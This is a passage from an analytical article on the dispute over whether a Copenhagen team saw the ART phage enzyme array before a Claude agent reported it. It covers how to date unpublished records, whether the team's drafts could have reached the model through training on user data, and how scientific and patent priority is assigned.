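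Neither side has reported what the system does for the phage. If the Copenhagen team did know, it would have a bigger result than Anthropic's and a good reason to keep quiet until it could publish. The team may also have been stuck. Biologists often hold back an unexplained system while they look for its function, because they value a paper that explains a function far more than one that reports an odd arrangement of genes. That would explain the four years without a publication, but Mestre hasn't given this reason.

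Some support comes from outside the team. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways to Claude's. Both remarks make it more plausible that a specialist in RTs had come across ART before September 2026, but neither is evidence about the Copenhagen team in particular. By "these systems", Shipman could have meant phage RTs with RNA beside them in general. His remark would be much stronger evidence if he had said which parts people knew about and since when.

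Mestre is the only member of the team quoted in these reports. He says "we" and "our", so colleagues should be able to confirm his account, but none has done so by name in this coverage. The coverage doesn't include a statement from the University of Copenhagen either, and the visible posts on Mestre's Bluesky page stop well before the dispute began. So far the only witness is Mestre, who has a good record in the field and an obvious interest in the answer.

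### What he shared with Claude

Anadolu reported in September that Mestre's team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, or since about autumn 2023. The work on the enzymes had started the year before. According to Bot Mutiny, the team used the models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with Claude in the process.

Mestre gave more detail in October. According to Recul, citing CNN's report, his private Claude account held his analyses of these systems, along with dissertation drafts. He also told Anadolu that he had discussed unpublished studies with Claude, and that extensions gave it access to parts of his research environment, including Slack messages and the Google Drive folders holding the team's projects.

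When a user pastes a draft into a conversation, Claude receives the text. An extension instead gives Claude permission to open files, and Claude normally opens only the ones it needs for a request. Claude could have had access to a folder about jumbotrons for a year without ever reading it. When Mestre says that Claude "could access" the Drive, he is describing a permission, and only the account's logs would show what Claude opened.

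Anadolu's September summary is also imprecise in reporting that Mestre said his team supplied important findings to Anthropic. He describes typing material into one of the company's products, or connecting files to it, which doesn't establish that anyone or anything at Anthropic could then use the material. The company denies that it could. Mestre says he used Claude heavily for this research, and Anthropic's reply in these reports doesn't dispute that.

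The headline on Martínez Ron's story quotes Mestre as saying that he will leave Claude and recommends looking for alternatives. He would be wise to export his conversations before he closes his account, since they may be some of the better evidence he has.

### The drafts and the thesis

The unpublished record therefore includes at least the analyses, the dissertation drafts, and the files and messages in the team's Drive and Slack. The analyses are the most promising because Recul's summary of the CNN report specifically connects them with "these systems" and mentions the drafts only alongside them. Recul does describe the finding as part of Mestre's unpublished doctoral work, which makes a chapter on jumbotrons more likely than the thesis title would suggest, but the existence of that chapter is still an inference.

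The thesis is evidently past the draft stage, since a university normally announces a defence only after the candidate has submitted the thesis. The announcement doesn't show whether he passed. Recul's statement that he used Claude "while completing a doctorate" suggests that he has finished, as does CNN's reference to his time in Copenhagen as doctoral research. The university could easily confirm this.

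The date he submitted the thesis matters more. His Bluesky profile still listed him as a doctoral student in October 2025. Unless the profile was out of date, he submitted the thesis after that, in the year before Anthropic's announcement or possibly later. If a thesis from early 2026, for example, described the array, it would show that the team knew about the array before Claude's search, but not that they knew about it in 2022.

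No record has been found that the thesis was deposited in a library or embargoed. An embargo would not be unusual, because doctoral students often ask a university to withhold a thesis that contains unpublished results, or remove the chapters with those results from the public version. The university offered copies on request, but a reader would still need to know whether the copy was the complete text that the examiners received.

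Nothing suggests that the team has released anything since the announcement. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*, the agency's own version of the October interview, still describes Mestre as a biologist who has not yet made his findings public. He may need his co-authors' agreement or want to save the findings for a paper. But the usual reason for secrecy, that a competitor might publish first, is much weaker now that Anthropic has published the main features of the system.

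### How to date unpublished work

A document that described ART before 23 September 2026 would be strong evidence, because as far as anyone has shown there was no public description to copy from. After that day anybody could write one. Whatever Mestre's team produces now will therefore persuade people only if something other than the team's own word fixes its date, and the kinds of record he is likely to have differ a lot in this respect:

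| Record | Who sets the date | What it could prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on his own computer | His computer | Very little alone | The owner can change the date |
| Google Drive history | Mostly Google | A text existed in this form by this day | Old versions of uploaded files normally disappear after 30 days |
| Code repository | His computer, then the hosting company at upload | When the team wrote code to look for the repeats | The owner can rewrite dates until someone else has a copy |
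| Email with an attachment | The mail servers at both ends | The recipient had the description by this day | It covers only what he attached |
| Slack messages | Slack | The team was discussing the repeats by this day | Slack's free plan deletes messages after a year |
| Claude conversations | Anthropic | What he showed Claude, and when | They can't go back to 2022 |
| Examiners' copies | The university and the examiners | What the thesis contained when he submitted it | They are probably from late 2025 or after |

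Code repositories are a good example of how a date can be both easy to fake and hard to fake. Most programmers track their changes with a program called Git, which computes a fingerprint for each saved version. The fingerprint is a long number that changes completely if anything in the version changes. Roughly, and with *H* for the function that computes it, the first two are:

*h*₁ = *H*(files₁, date₁)

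*h*₂ = *H*(files₂, date₂, *h*₁)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so if Mestre altered the date of the first version today, *h*₁ and every later fingerprint would change. But he could recompute them all, and the new history would look consistent. The chain helps only if somebody else already had *h*₂, for example because Mestre had uploaded the repository to a hosting company or a colleague at another university had downloaded it. Changing anything earlier in the chain would then produce an *h*₂ that didn't match the outside copy.

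A team that wants to keep a result secret can use the same trick deliberately, by computing the fingerprint of a draft and posting the number in public. Nobody can work out the draft from the number, but once the team releases the draft, anyone can compute the fingerprint again and, if it matches, see that the file existed on the day of the post. This is free and takes about a minute. There is no sign that the Copenhagen team did it, and a fingerprint posted now can't show that a file existed before September 2026.

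Email is probably the most practical source. Many mail servers attach a digital signature to each outgoing message. The signature covers the text and usually the date, so a later change to either would invalidate it. Old signatures can be awkward to check because organisations periodically replace their signing keys. Even without a valid signature, a recipient outside the team could produce their own copy. Four years of research should have left quite a few such messages to collaborators, journal editors or conference organisers.

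The Claude account is at the centre of Mestre's worry, but the dates on its conversations come from Anthropic, the party with the least reason to help him. If he published a conversation from early 2025 in which he asked about a row of repeats beside a phage RT, Anthropic could confirm or deny the date from whatever records it still had, though it would be awkward for the company to dispute its own timestamps. The conversation would show both that he knew about the array and that Claude had received a description of it.

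Mestre needs a record whose content matches the announced finding, as well as a secure date. Two invented examples show the difference. A spreadsheet from October 2022 that listed 60 unusual RTs and the names of the phages that carry them, with a date confirmed by a Google record, would prove only that he had the enzyme, which Anthropic has never claimed to have discovered. A slide from March 2025 that showed an RT gene, a second gene and a row of 200-letter repeats, and that Mestre had emailed to a collaborator in another country, would show that someone had seen the array and the partner gene 18 months before the announcement.

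Mestre needs only one authentic document to establish that the team had seen something by a certain date. He would choose which documents to show, and for many questions that would be a serious problem, but withholding others wouldn't undermine this claim.

The quickest check would be to ask Mestre's three examiners, which needs no forensic work. They have presumably read the thesis, and any of them could say whether it describes an RT beside a row of repeats in jumbo phages, and when the university sent it to them. If the chapter is under embargo, they may feel bound by confidentiality, but Mestre could release them from it.

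## Could the Copenhagen work have influenced Anthropic's result?

Nobody has produced evidence that the Copenhagen work influenced Anthropic's result, but people outside the company can't rule it out. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained Claude on his conversations, which the company denies. Anthropic's records of the search show a plausible way an agent could have found the array without his help. Expert staff at Anthropic shaped the search, but they could have done so without knowing about the work in Copenhagen.

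The answer affects who deserves credit. If the agents did not draw on the Copenhagen work, two groups made the same observation independently, as often happens in science. If Claude identified the array partly because it had been exposed to Mestre's drafts, Anthropic's result would derive partly from his work, even if nobody at the company knew. In September, according to Anadolu Ajansı, Mestre asked whether the AI had reached the result by its own reasoning or whether his team's work had partly guided it.

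Rodríguez Mestre has raised the possibility that the Copenhagen work influenced Anthropic's result, but he has not accused anyone of deliberate copying. According to Recul's summary of his CNN interview, he thinks it more plausible that prior scientific knowledge and human direction played a much larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. The headlines went further. In Martínez Ron's, he suspects that AI "has stolen" his ideas, and Sabah asked whether an AI that feeds on human work might have committed "theft". Theft suggests that somebody knowingly took something, whereas a model could learn from a draft in training without anyone having read it.

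### Training on his conversations

Claude doesn't have a single memory that all its users share. Anthropic runs many copies of each model, and a copy helping Mestre with a draft doesn't pass the draft on to a copy searching a DNA database. For the information to reach the search without a person passing it on, Anthropic would have to save his conversations and use them to train a later model, and that model would have to retain something useful. Mestre told the New York Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models", as Bot Mutiny quotes him.

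Anthropic told the Times that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. Mestre doesn't dispute the first statement, since his work was unpublished. The second, if it is true without qualification, rules out training on user transcripts, the route that worries him most.

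Anthropic's terms for user data changed while Mestre was using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services. Previously, Anthropic trained on a consumer's conversations only if the consumer had opted in. Under the new policy, effective 25 September 2025, it could train on them unless the consumer opted out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept the new terms and choose whether to allow training.

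The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including programming sessions in Claude Code on those accounts. It did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Education or software that reaches Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API). For Mestre, the possibilities are roughly these:

| Account and setting | Conversations before the change | Conversations after the change |
|---|---|---|
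| Consumer plan, training on | Available for training only if he had opted in, or resumed them later | Available unless he deleted them |
| Consumer plan, training off | Available only if he had opted in at the time | Not available, with exceptions for safety reviews and feedback |
| Work, Education or API | Outside the 2025 change | Outside the 2025 change |

Mestre's plan and training setting are unknown. Recul calls the account "private", which suggests a consumer plan, but a private account could have training on or off. His colleagues may also have used their own accounts, and any who left training on could have exposed the same drafts. In October, Mestre told Anadolu that AI companies should obtain explicit consent instead of relying on unclear default options, as Sabah reported. He also asked for a clear separation between what a model reads while helping a user and what the company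 trains it on. Perhaps he had left the default on, but he could equally have been making a general point.

That separation matters for the files in his Google Drive. In its 2025 notice, Anthropic refers to "chats and coding sessions" and doesn't mention documents that Claude opens through an extension. If Claude quoted a document in its answer, the quotation would presumably be part of the chat.

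Mestre says his team knew about the repeats by about September 2025, almost exactly when Anthropic's terms changed. The terms did not allow Anthropic to train on his earlier conversations about the repeats unless he had opted in or later resumed those conversations. But he was apparently still a doctoral student in October 2025, so he may well have shown Claude some of his drafts under the new terms. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026, mentions that the company had already announced Mythos 5, the model behind the ART search. The most likely window for this route therefore runs from about October 2025 to whenever Anthropic stopped collecting training data for Mythos 5, and it must be shorter than a year.

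The exceptions for people who opt out are narrow. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may still process their conversations if they are flagged for a safety review or sent in as feedback. The first exception could apply here, because the company blocks some biology research in its most capable public model, and a long discussion of viral genes could plausibly trigger a flag. Even so, processing a conversation for safety is very different from teaching a model to find enzymes.

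Anthropic's denial is also slightly odd given its own terms. In 2025 it asked consumers to let it train on their conversations, saying this would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. A year later it said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts. Both statements can be true if Anthropic had permission to use the conversations but didn't use them for Mythos 5. They can also both be true if "transcripts" meant raw conversations and excluded text the company had filtered first, but the denial would then be much weaker. Anthropic could settle this by naming the model and saying whether any stage of its training used consumer conversations in any form.

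Anthropic could also test the route directly by searching Mythos 5's training data for "jumbotron" near "phage", and for sentences from Mestre's drafts. No one has shown that the nickname was public in this sense before September 2026, so a match would be hard to explain innocently.

An outsider would need a statistical test. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. For a passage of *n* tokens, the model's average surprise is

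*L* = −(1/*n*) × [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ]

A model usually has a lower *L* on passages it was trained on. Suppose Mestre compares one paragraph that he pasted into Claude in early 2026 with 19 similar ones that he never shared with any AI. If Mythos 5 was trained on none of them, the pasted paragraph has a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest *L*, so one such result would mean little. But if he tested ten pasted paragraphs, each with its own 19 unshared paragraphs, and five of the ten had the lowest *L* in their groups, that would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

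This test needs the model's probabilities, so Anthropic would have to run it or let someone else run it. The test would have to use Mythos 5 as it was before the announcement, since later models may have been trained on news about jumbotrons. A negative result would be less informative than a positive one, because a model can learn a fact without memorising the paragraph that contained it.

### Access by Anthropic's staff

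Someone at Anthropic could instead have read Mestre's conversations and pointed the search towards the right enzymes. This route would best fit the word "theft", but there is no evidence that it happened, Mestre doesn't allege it, and Anthropic says its molecular biology team can't see user transcripts.

Anthropic's statement covers only one team. Someone at the company can presumably see some conversations, since it reviews those that its safety systems flag. The biologists are also not fully separate from the people who train the model, as Anthropic explains in the announcement that one team both teaches Claude biology and carries out the laboratory experiments.

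Still, the way the search ran makes deliberate copying seem unlikely. Someone who had read about jumbotrons could simply have told an agent to examine that RT, but ART came from a side investigation within a very broad survey. An employee who wanted to plant the idea would have had to leave no trace in the prompt or the session records. Anthropic keeps those records, so an independent auditor could read them. If the company logs access to user accounts, the auditor could also check whether anyone had opened Mestre's, and would not need to publish anything about other users.

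### What Claude could have learned from published work

Mythos 5's training data very probably included some of Mestre's published work, because developers train large language models on a great deal of scientific text. The agent also compared its find with known families, as 张 reports, and Mestre helped to define many of them. His work therefore almost certainly influenced the search as reference material. Scientists acknowledge this kind of influence with a citation, and it would not make ART a Copenhagen discovery.

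The published work could have helped an agent recognise that an RT was unusual. Nobody has shown that it describes the array beside the enzyme, so there is no reason to think the agent learned about the array from it. The model's training data might also have included the array itself, as part of a public phage genome, but that would be raw sequence and not anyone's analysis of it.

According to 张, the agent also searched the literature, but only after it had spotted the repeats. If the session record lists every query the agent ran and every page it opened, a reader could check whether it found anything from Copenhagen. A conference abstract or a public copy of the thesis that described the array could have influenced the result if it was online before the search or before Anthropic finished collecting the model's training data.

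### How much Anthropic's biologists directed

Human direction is the one influence that everybody accepts to some degree. The work divided roughly as follows, according to Yoon and colleagues except where the table says otherwise:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing RTs as the subject | Anthropic's scientists |
| Preparing the dataset | Experts, before the search began, according to Mestre |
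| Searching, scoring and writing reports | Claude agents |
| Noticing the array | A Claude agent |
| Reviewing the reports | People |
| Analysing ART further | The scientists directed, and Claude wrote and ran the code |
| Laboratory experiments | Anthropic's scientists |

Anthropic's descriptions don't quite agree. In the announcement, the company says that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". But as Bot Mutiny points out, Yoon and colleagues describe a second phase, after the search, in which "the authors directed the analysis". The two accounts are consistent only if the announcement refers to the search alone. Dario Amodei called ART a "Claude-led discovery", but also wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found it. Similarly, Bassi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, for *Smithsonian* magazine,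 that the AI did it "mostly on its own".

An initial prompt can also supply a lot of human knowledge, even when a project has "minimal human involvement". Anthropic's August post on protein design gives an example from a different project, in which Claude designed small proteins that stick to chosen targets. The company gave Claude no scientific guidance once the work had started, but the prompt ran to roughly 30,000 tokens, perhaps 20,000 words, and Claude also had a collection of papers on protein design. The same post includes a chemistry task with a two-sentence prompt. Both runs were autonomous once they had begun, but the people who wrote the protein design prompt had contributed far more.

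Press accounts of ART shorten the prompt to a single instruction, to find new and interesting RTs. Claude's autonomy depends less on the prompt's length than on whether the full instructions mentioned repeats, non-coding RNA or the DNA beside the RT gene. Yoon and his colleagues knew that bacterial RTs often work with RNA from neighbouring DNA. If they told the agents this, Claude would have been following a good tip when it looked there; otherwise, it deserves more credit for that choice than its critics give it.

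Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, emphasized the experts' role. According to Recul, he told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" very well when specialists direct them, and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed by the agent, which he thought had taken a broad direction and then used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. He considered this a real change, but warned that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. According to 张, Feng Zhang called ART an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery.

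Lucas Harrington, another biologist, objected to the word "discovery". In a widely shared post, which the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed, he argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), reported his objection and largely agreed with it, but also considered narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few to be legitimate scientific work, and thought it notable that a general-purpose chatbot had done it.

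"Autonomous" seems a fair description of the 21.5 hours of searching, if the preprint's account is right, but not of the whole project. Yoon and colleagues use the word fairly carefully in their abstract, where they conclude that language models can "autonomously detect anomalies and drive analyses to initiate biological discoveries", not complete them. Mestre's preferred term, AI-assisted science, suits the project as a whole but understates the agent's role in noticing the array, if nobody had told it to look for one.

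Mestre's argument that experts guided Claude would hold even if none of them had heard of jumbotrons. The Copenhagen work would have influenced that guidance only if someone on Anthropic's team had heard the idea, say in a talk or from a colleague, and had let it affect the choice of RTs or the decision to pursue this particular report. Seth Shipman's remark that many in the field knew about these systems makes that conceivable, and Anthropic's denial doesn't address it. No one has offered evidence that it happened. The simplest test would be to ask the six authors what they had heard about phage RTs with repeat arrays, and when.

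### The case for an independent find

It would not be a great coincidence if both groups found the array independently, since they had access to the same public genomes and the repeats lie right beside the gene. Harrington's criticism helps Anthropic here, because if odd clusters of genes and repeats are easy to find, it is unsurprising that two groups found the same one.

Anthropic's best direct evidence is the record of the session, in which the agent called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular" and correctly described the repeats in it before searching the literature. If the record is complete, the agent didn't get the idea from a paper it had just read or from a person who intervened at that point.

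The record is weaker evidence against an influence from training, because what a model writes while it works doesn't fully explain why it does what it does. A model trained on Mestre's drafts might be slightly more likely to look beside this RT, or to treat the repeats as important, without mentioning Copenhagen or being able to trace the tendency to a source.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider starts with a 10% suspicion that his conversations influenced the model. The outsider might expect a transcript like this one 90% of the time if they hadn't, and 60% of the time if they had, since even a primed agent would probably describe the repeats as it saw them. The transcript then lowers the odds of influence from 1:9 to 1:13.5, or about 7%, so it favours independence only modestly. A transcript containing the word "jumbotron" would have raised the odds of influence by much more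 than this one lowers them.

The preprint's analysis of the model's internal signals provides evidence that the transcript can't. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it, and researchers can look for patterns in those numbers that become active for a particular kind of input. Yoon and colleagues found signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, and they attribute the agent's recognition of the array to these signals. The strongest support for this causal claim would be an experiment in which suppressing the signals stops the model from recognizing the repeats.

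If the attribution is right, Claude saw the array by applying a general ability to detect repeats to the sequence it was reading, and didn't need to remember anything about ART. But DNA is full of repeats, most of which aren't worth reporting, and the signals don't explain why Claude was looking there or why it thought these repeats were worth pursuing. A memory of the Copenhagen work could have affected either decision.

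Two experiments would test this more directly. Researchers could show Mythos 5 the RT gene without the neighbouring DNA and ask what lies beside it. If the model predicted a row of units about 200 letters long, it would have learned about the array somewhere, though possibly from the raw genome. They could also hide invented arrays beside unrelated genes in a large set of sequences and count how often the agents reported them. If the agents reported these arrays, which nobody could have described to Claude, about as readily as the real one, there would be little reason to think Mestre's drafts had influenced the result.

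Anthropic could also repeat the search with an older model whose training data ended before the terms changed in 2025. If that model also picked out the array, it would be good evidence that Claude could have found it without the drafts Mestre wrote later. If it missed the array, we would learn much less, because older models are generally worse at this kind of work.

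## Who has priority when one group found something first but did not publish it?

In science, priority normally goes to whoever first makes a finding public. By that rule, Anthropic has priority for the ART array and, as far as anyone has shown, for the partner gene, since no one has found a description of either from before 23 September 2026. It does not have priority for the enzyme, which it says earlier studies had identified. The Copenhagen team may still have seen the array first. If it can prove that, biologists would probably treat it as an independent discoverer, and it still has time to use a journal policy for researchers who were "scooped", meaning that a rival published first.

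### Four ways to be first

Mestre and Anthropic could both be right, because "first" can mean the first to observe something, disclose it, demonstrate it by experiment or file for a patent.

The first person to observe the array was the one who recognised that its repeats needed explaining, not whoever sequenced these phages and had the array in their files. Mestre claims to have been that person.

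Anthropic was first to disclose, unless an earlier talk or thesis turns up. Biologists usually disclose findings in a paper or preprint, but they would also count a thesis that anyone can obtain. This could matter here because Danish universities hold doctoral defences in public. If Mestre defended his thesis before 23 September and described the array there, he disclosed it before Anthropic did, even if few people attended.

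Anthropic also leads on experiments, though on a narrow point. Its scientists showed that the array produces separate short RNAs, while the Copenhagen team hasn't reported any experiments. Recul reports that Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that Anthropic's results "don't demonstrate gene editing" or explain the mechanism.

Under US patent law, priority for applications filed since March 2013 goes to the first inventor to file, as it already did in most other countries. The long American dispute over CRISPR patents was about who invented first because the original applications were filed before that date. An invention must also be new to be patented. In Europe, almost any public disclosure before the filing date means it no longer counts as new, so Anthropic's paper would block a later European application on whatever it describes. In the United States,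 inventors have a year to file after their own disclosure, or after a disclosure by someone who got the invention "directly or indirectly" from them. If Anthropic's result did derive from Mestre's files, he could in principle file in the United States until 23 September 2027. Whether a model's training counts as an indirect route would be a new question for a court.

Neither side has much to patent yet. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent natural DNA merely for having isolated it. An applicant must also state a specific use, and in 2005 an American appeals court refused a patent on gene fragments because the applicant didn't know what the genes did. Anthropic would also have to name a human inventor, since American courts accept no other kind, and that becomes harder the more firmly it says that Claude made the discovery by itself. No application on ART has surfaced,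 but patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months, so one filed in September 2026 wouldn't appear until March 2028.

### Why credit follows disclosure

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard explanation in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Scientists who publish a result give up nearly all ownership of it, since anyone may then use it without paying or asking. They keep only the recognition for finding it. That recognition is in effect what they receive in return for giving the result away, which a scientist who hasn't published has not yet done.

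In a 1942 essay, Merton had already used Henry Cavendish as an example of a scientist who left findings unpublished. Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, worked out several laws of electricity but recorded them only in his notebooks. James Clerk Maxwell published the notebooks in 1879, about a century after the experiments. By then Charles-Augustin de Coulomb and Georg Ohm had independently found and published the laws, which still carry their names. Historians credit Cavendish with finding them first, but physicists learned nothing from his work on them in the decades before Maxwell published it.

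In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton argued that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. If he was right, most discoveries would have been made without the person who gets the credit, and that person contributes by making them available sooner. ART may be an example. Seth Shipman's remark that many in the field knew about these systems suggests that somebody would have published the array eventually, but until 23 September nobody had.

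Scientists have sometimes recognised work that its author had kept private. The French Academy of Sciences accepted sealed, dated envelopes that a scientist could later have opened to prove what they had known. Posting a draft's digital fingerprint works on the same idea. Charles Darwin had written an essay on natural selection in 1844 but had not published it when, in June 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript with much the same theory. Darwin's friends arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear both men's work together on 1 July. They included part of a letter that Darwin had sent to the American botanist Asa Gray in September 1857, so that Gray could vouch for what Darwin had known and when.

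The Copenhagen team is in a worse position than Darwin was, because Wallace hadn't published when his manuscript reached Darwin, so the two could still share first publication. Darwin's case still shows that scientists will share credit based on a private document if they trust its date.

A serious argument against tying credit to disclosure is that it rewards haste. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested this in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), using a public archive of protein structures, whose quality biologists can score fairly objectively. They found that teams working on the proteins with the most potential, where competition was fiercest, finished sooner and produced worse structures. A team that spends four years trying to find out what an odd system does is behaving as most people would want scientists to, but the rule gives it no credit for that time.

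Fast AI searches make this worse. If agents can go through 200,000 clusters of enzymes in a day, a company could post many unexplained oddities and take priority from the specialists who were still working on them. Similar complaints have arisen outside biology. According to *Media Monitor*, a mathematician has accused OpenAI's models of using some of his work without credit.

But giving credit for private observation seems worse, because anyone could claim a discovery after reading about it, and the people with the best claims would have less reason to tell anybody. The objection is better aimed at how much credit the winner gets, though the penalty for coming second is smaller than many scientists expect. *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compared teams that had independently solved the same protein structure and found that the second paper received about 20% fewer citations than the first,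 or roughly 45% of the two papers' combined total. A team that comes second therefore keeps a good part of the credit, provided it publishes.

### Would a journal still take a Copenhagen paper?

Many journals ask for novelty, so a scooped team may have trouble publishing its finished work. *PLOS Biology* changed its policy to address this and explained why in a 2018 editorial, *The Importance of Being Second*. The journal will still consider a study submitted within six months after another group publishes similar work. Its editors argued that two teams who independently reach the same result have in effect replicated it, which makes the result more reliable.

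It isn't obvious when the six months would begin for ART, since Anthropic released a preprint and there is no sign yet of a journal version. The Copenhagen team would be in time on any of the plausible readings:

| If the six months start with | Start | The team must submit by |
|---|---|---|
| The preprint on Anthropic's website | 23 September 2026 | 23 March 2027 |
| The version on bioRxiv | 11 October 2026 | 11 April 2027 |
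| Publication in a journal | Not yet | Six months after publication |

On the strictest reading, the team had about 15 weeks left in early December. That is tight for new experiments but long enough to write up existing results, and Mestre says there are already drafts.

*eLife* takes a different approach, which Eve Marder, then one of its editors, described in *Beyond scoops to best practices* (2017). The journal doesn't turn down a manuscript because a competitor has published during its review or revision. This protects only manuscripts already with the journal, so a paper that Copenhagen submitted now would not qualify automatically. It might not need the protection, because since 2023 *eLife* has published every paper that its editors send out for review, together with the reviews. The team would only have to persuade an editor that the paper was worth reviewing.

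Both policies protect a team's chance to publish, but they don't change who was first. The team would also have to show that it had done the work independently. A paper with analyses from 2022 and sequences that Anthropic never mentioned would easily show this. A paper that reported only the features in Anthropic's preprint would raise the suspicion, perhaps unfairly, that the team had repeated the analysis after reading about it.

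### Šikšnys and the CRISPR paper that came second

Virginijus Šikšnys, a biochemist at Vilnius University in Lithuania, is the best-known recent scientist to have submitted early and published late. In 2012 his team showed that the protein Cas9 cuts DNA at a site specified by a piece of RNA, and that changing the RNA changes the site. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier led a team that reached the same conclusion. The dates, most of which Eric Lander set out in *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), ran as follows:

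| Date in 2012 | Vilnius team | Doudna and Charpentier's team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Files a patent application | |
| 6 April | Submits its paper to *Cell*, which rejects it within a week without sending it to reviewers | |
| 21 May | Submits to *PNAS* | |
| 25 May | | Files a patent application |
| 8 June | | Submits its paper to *Science* |
| 28 June | | *Science* publishes the paper online |
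| 4 September | *PNAS* publishes the paper online | |

Šikšnys was ahead of Doudna and Charpentier at every step except publication, and his paper came out 68 days after theirs. *Science* took 20 days to publish their paper, while *PNAS* took 106 days to publish his. Most people now associate the discovery with Doudna and Charpentier, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry without him.

Doudna and Charpentier's team got more of the credit partly because *Science* published their paper quickly, but they also showed that Cas9 needs a second RNA, and joined the two RNAs into a single guide that laboratories could make easily. The Vilnius paper had neither result. So even someone who ranked the papers by submission date might reasonably have given more credit to the one that came out first. Šikšnys still received considerable recognition, including a share of the 2018 Kavli Prize with Doudna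 and Charpentier, and his university obtained an American patent.

Mestre's position only partly resembles that of Šikšnys. Two journals had Šikšnys's submission on file, and his patent application was even older, so his claim didn't depend on his word alone. His complete paper came out within ten weeks of his rivals'. The Copenhagen team isn't known to have submitted a paper anywhere, and there was no sign of a preprint from it ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement. If the team does have a submission on file, the two cases would be much more alike, and the journal's editor could confirm the submission by email.

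### Penadés and Google's AI co-scientist

José Penadés's case looks closer to ART because it involves an AI and an unpublished result about phages. He and Tiago Costa, both at Imperial College London, describe it in *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Penadés studies stretches of bacterial DNA that spread by exploiting phages. One family of them makes its own phage heads, the shells that hold DNA, but no tails. A head can't get into a cell without a tail, yet this family had reached many species. The heads leave the burst cell without tails and attach to loose tails from various phages outside it. The tail then determines which bacteria the particle can enter. For years, his team had assumed that the particles were already complete and infectious when they left the cell.

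Google had given Costa early access to its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. He first asked it about conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA between bacteria, and it produced five hypotheses that his laboratory would have needed months to check. Penadés realized they could test it faster by asking a question that his team had already answered but not published. They gave it the question and some background, but not the unpublished data. One of its top hypotheses was that the heads interact with tails from different phages. It also suggested looking at two proteins, the adapter and the connector, which the team knew were important for joining the head to the tail.

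Penadés was impressed, but he said the system's output gave the final picture without an explanation of how it came about, and lacked many of the new concepts in his paper.

People then argued about how much relevant work the system had access to. In March 2025 Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements steal phage tails, and that the system had received it. At the time, the group thought this happened only inside an infected cell, so the AI may have got the answer by overlooking that assumed limit. Penadés told Le Page that all the pieces were already public but scattered. Combining them is still useful, but it is a smaller achievement than the first headlines implied.

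Nobody disputed priority, mainly because the people with the unpublished result had set up the test themselves. They knew what they had given the system, and they released their own paper at about the same time as Google's. *Cell* published their paper later in 2025. In the ART dispute, Mestre learned of the overlap from an announcement, and he can't list what Mythos 5 had been exposed to.

The two cases also differ because Google's system proposed an explanation that the Imperial team had experiments to support, while Claude found an arrangement of DNA and had no confirmed explanation for it. The argument over the 2023 paper is still a useful warning for ART, because most of what an unpublished result depends on can be public. An AI could have combined the phage genomes, the RNA data and Mestre's surveys without seeing anything private.

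### Applying the rule to each part of ART

If priority follows disclosure, nobody has priority for ART as a whole, and the answer changes from part to part:

| Part | Earliest known public disclosure | Earlier private claim | Priority on present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT | The earlier studies that Anthropic acknowledges | Copenhagen, 2022 | The earlier studies |
| Partner gene | Anthropic, 23 September 2026 | None that is specific | Anthropic |
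| Array | Anthropic, 23 September 2026 | Copenhagen, by about September 2025 | Anthropic |
| RNA from the array | Raw data in an earlier phage study; Anthropic's interpretation, 23 September 2026 | Copenhagen, "related molecules", undated | Anthropic for the interpretation |
| Name | "ART", 23 September 2026; "jumbotrons", 27 September 2026 | "Jumbotrons", date unknown | Anthropic by four days |
| Function | None | None | Open |

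The RT row is the least contested, but it's hard to match to an exact paper. Sharifi and Ye published a large collection of bacterial RTs in December 2021, six months before Mestre's survey of the UG/Abi group. But they searched bacterial genomes, and many jumbo phages never insert their DNA into a bacterium's chromosome, so their collection could easily have missed an ART enzyme. Mestre would share credit for the RT only if the enzyme is in his published data.

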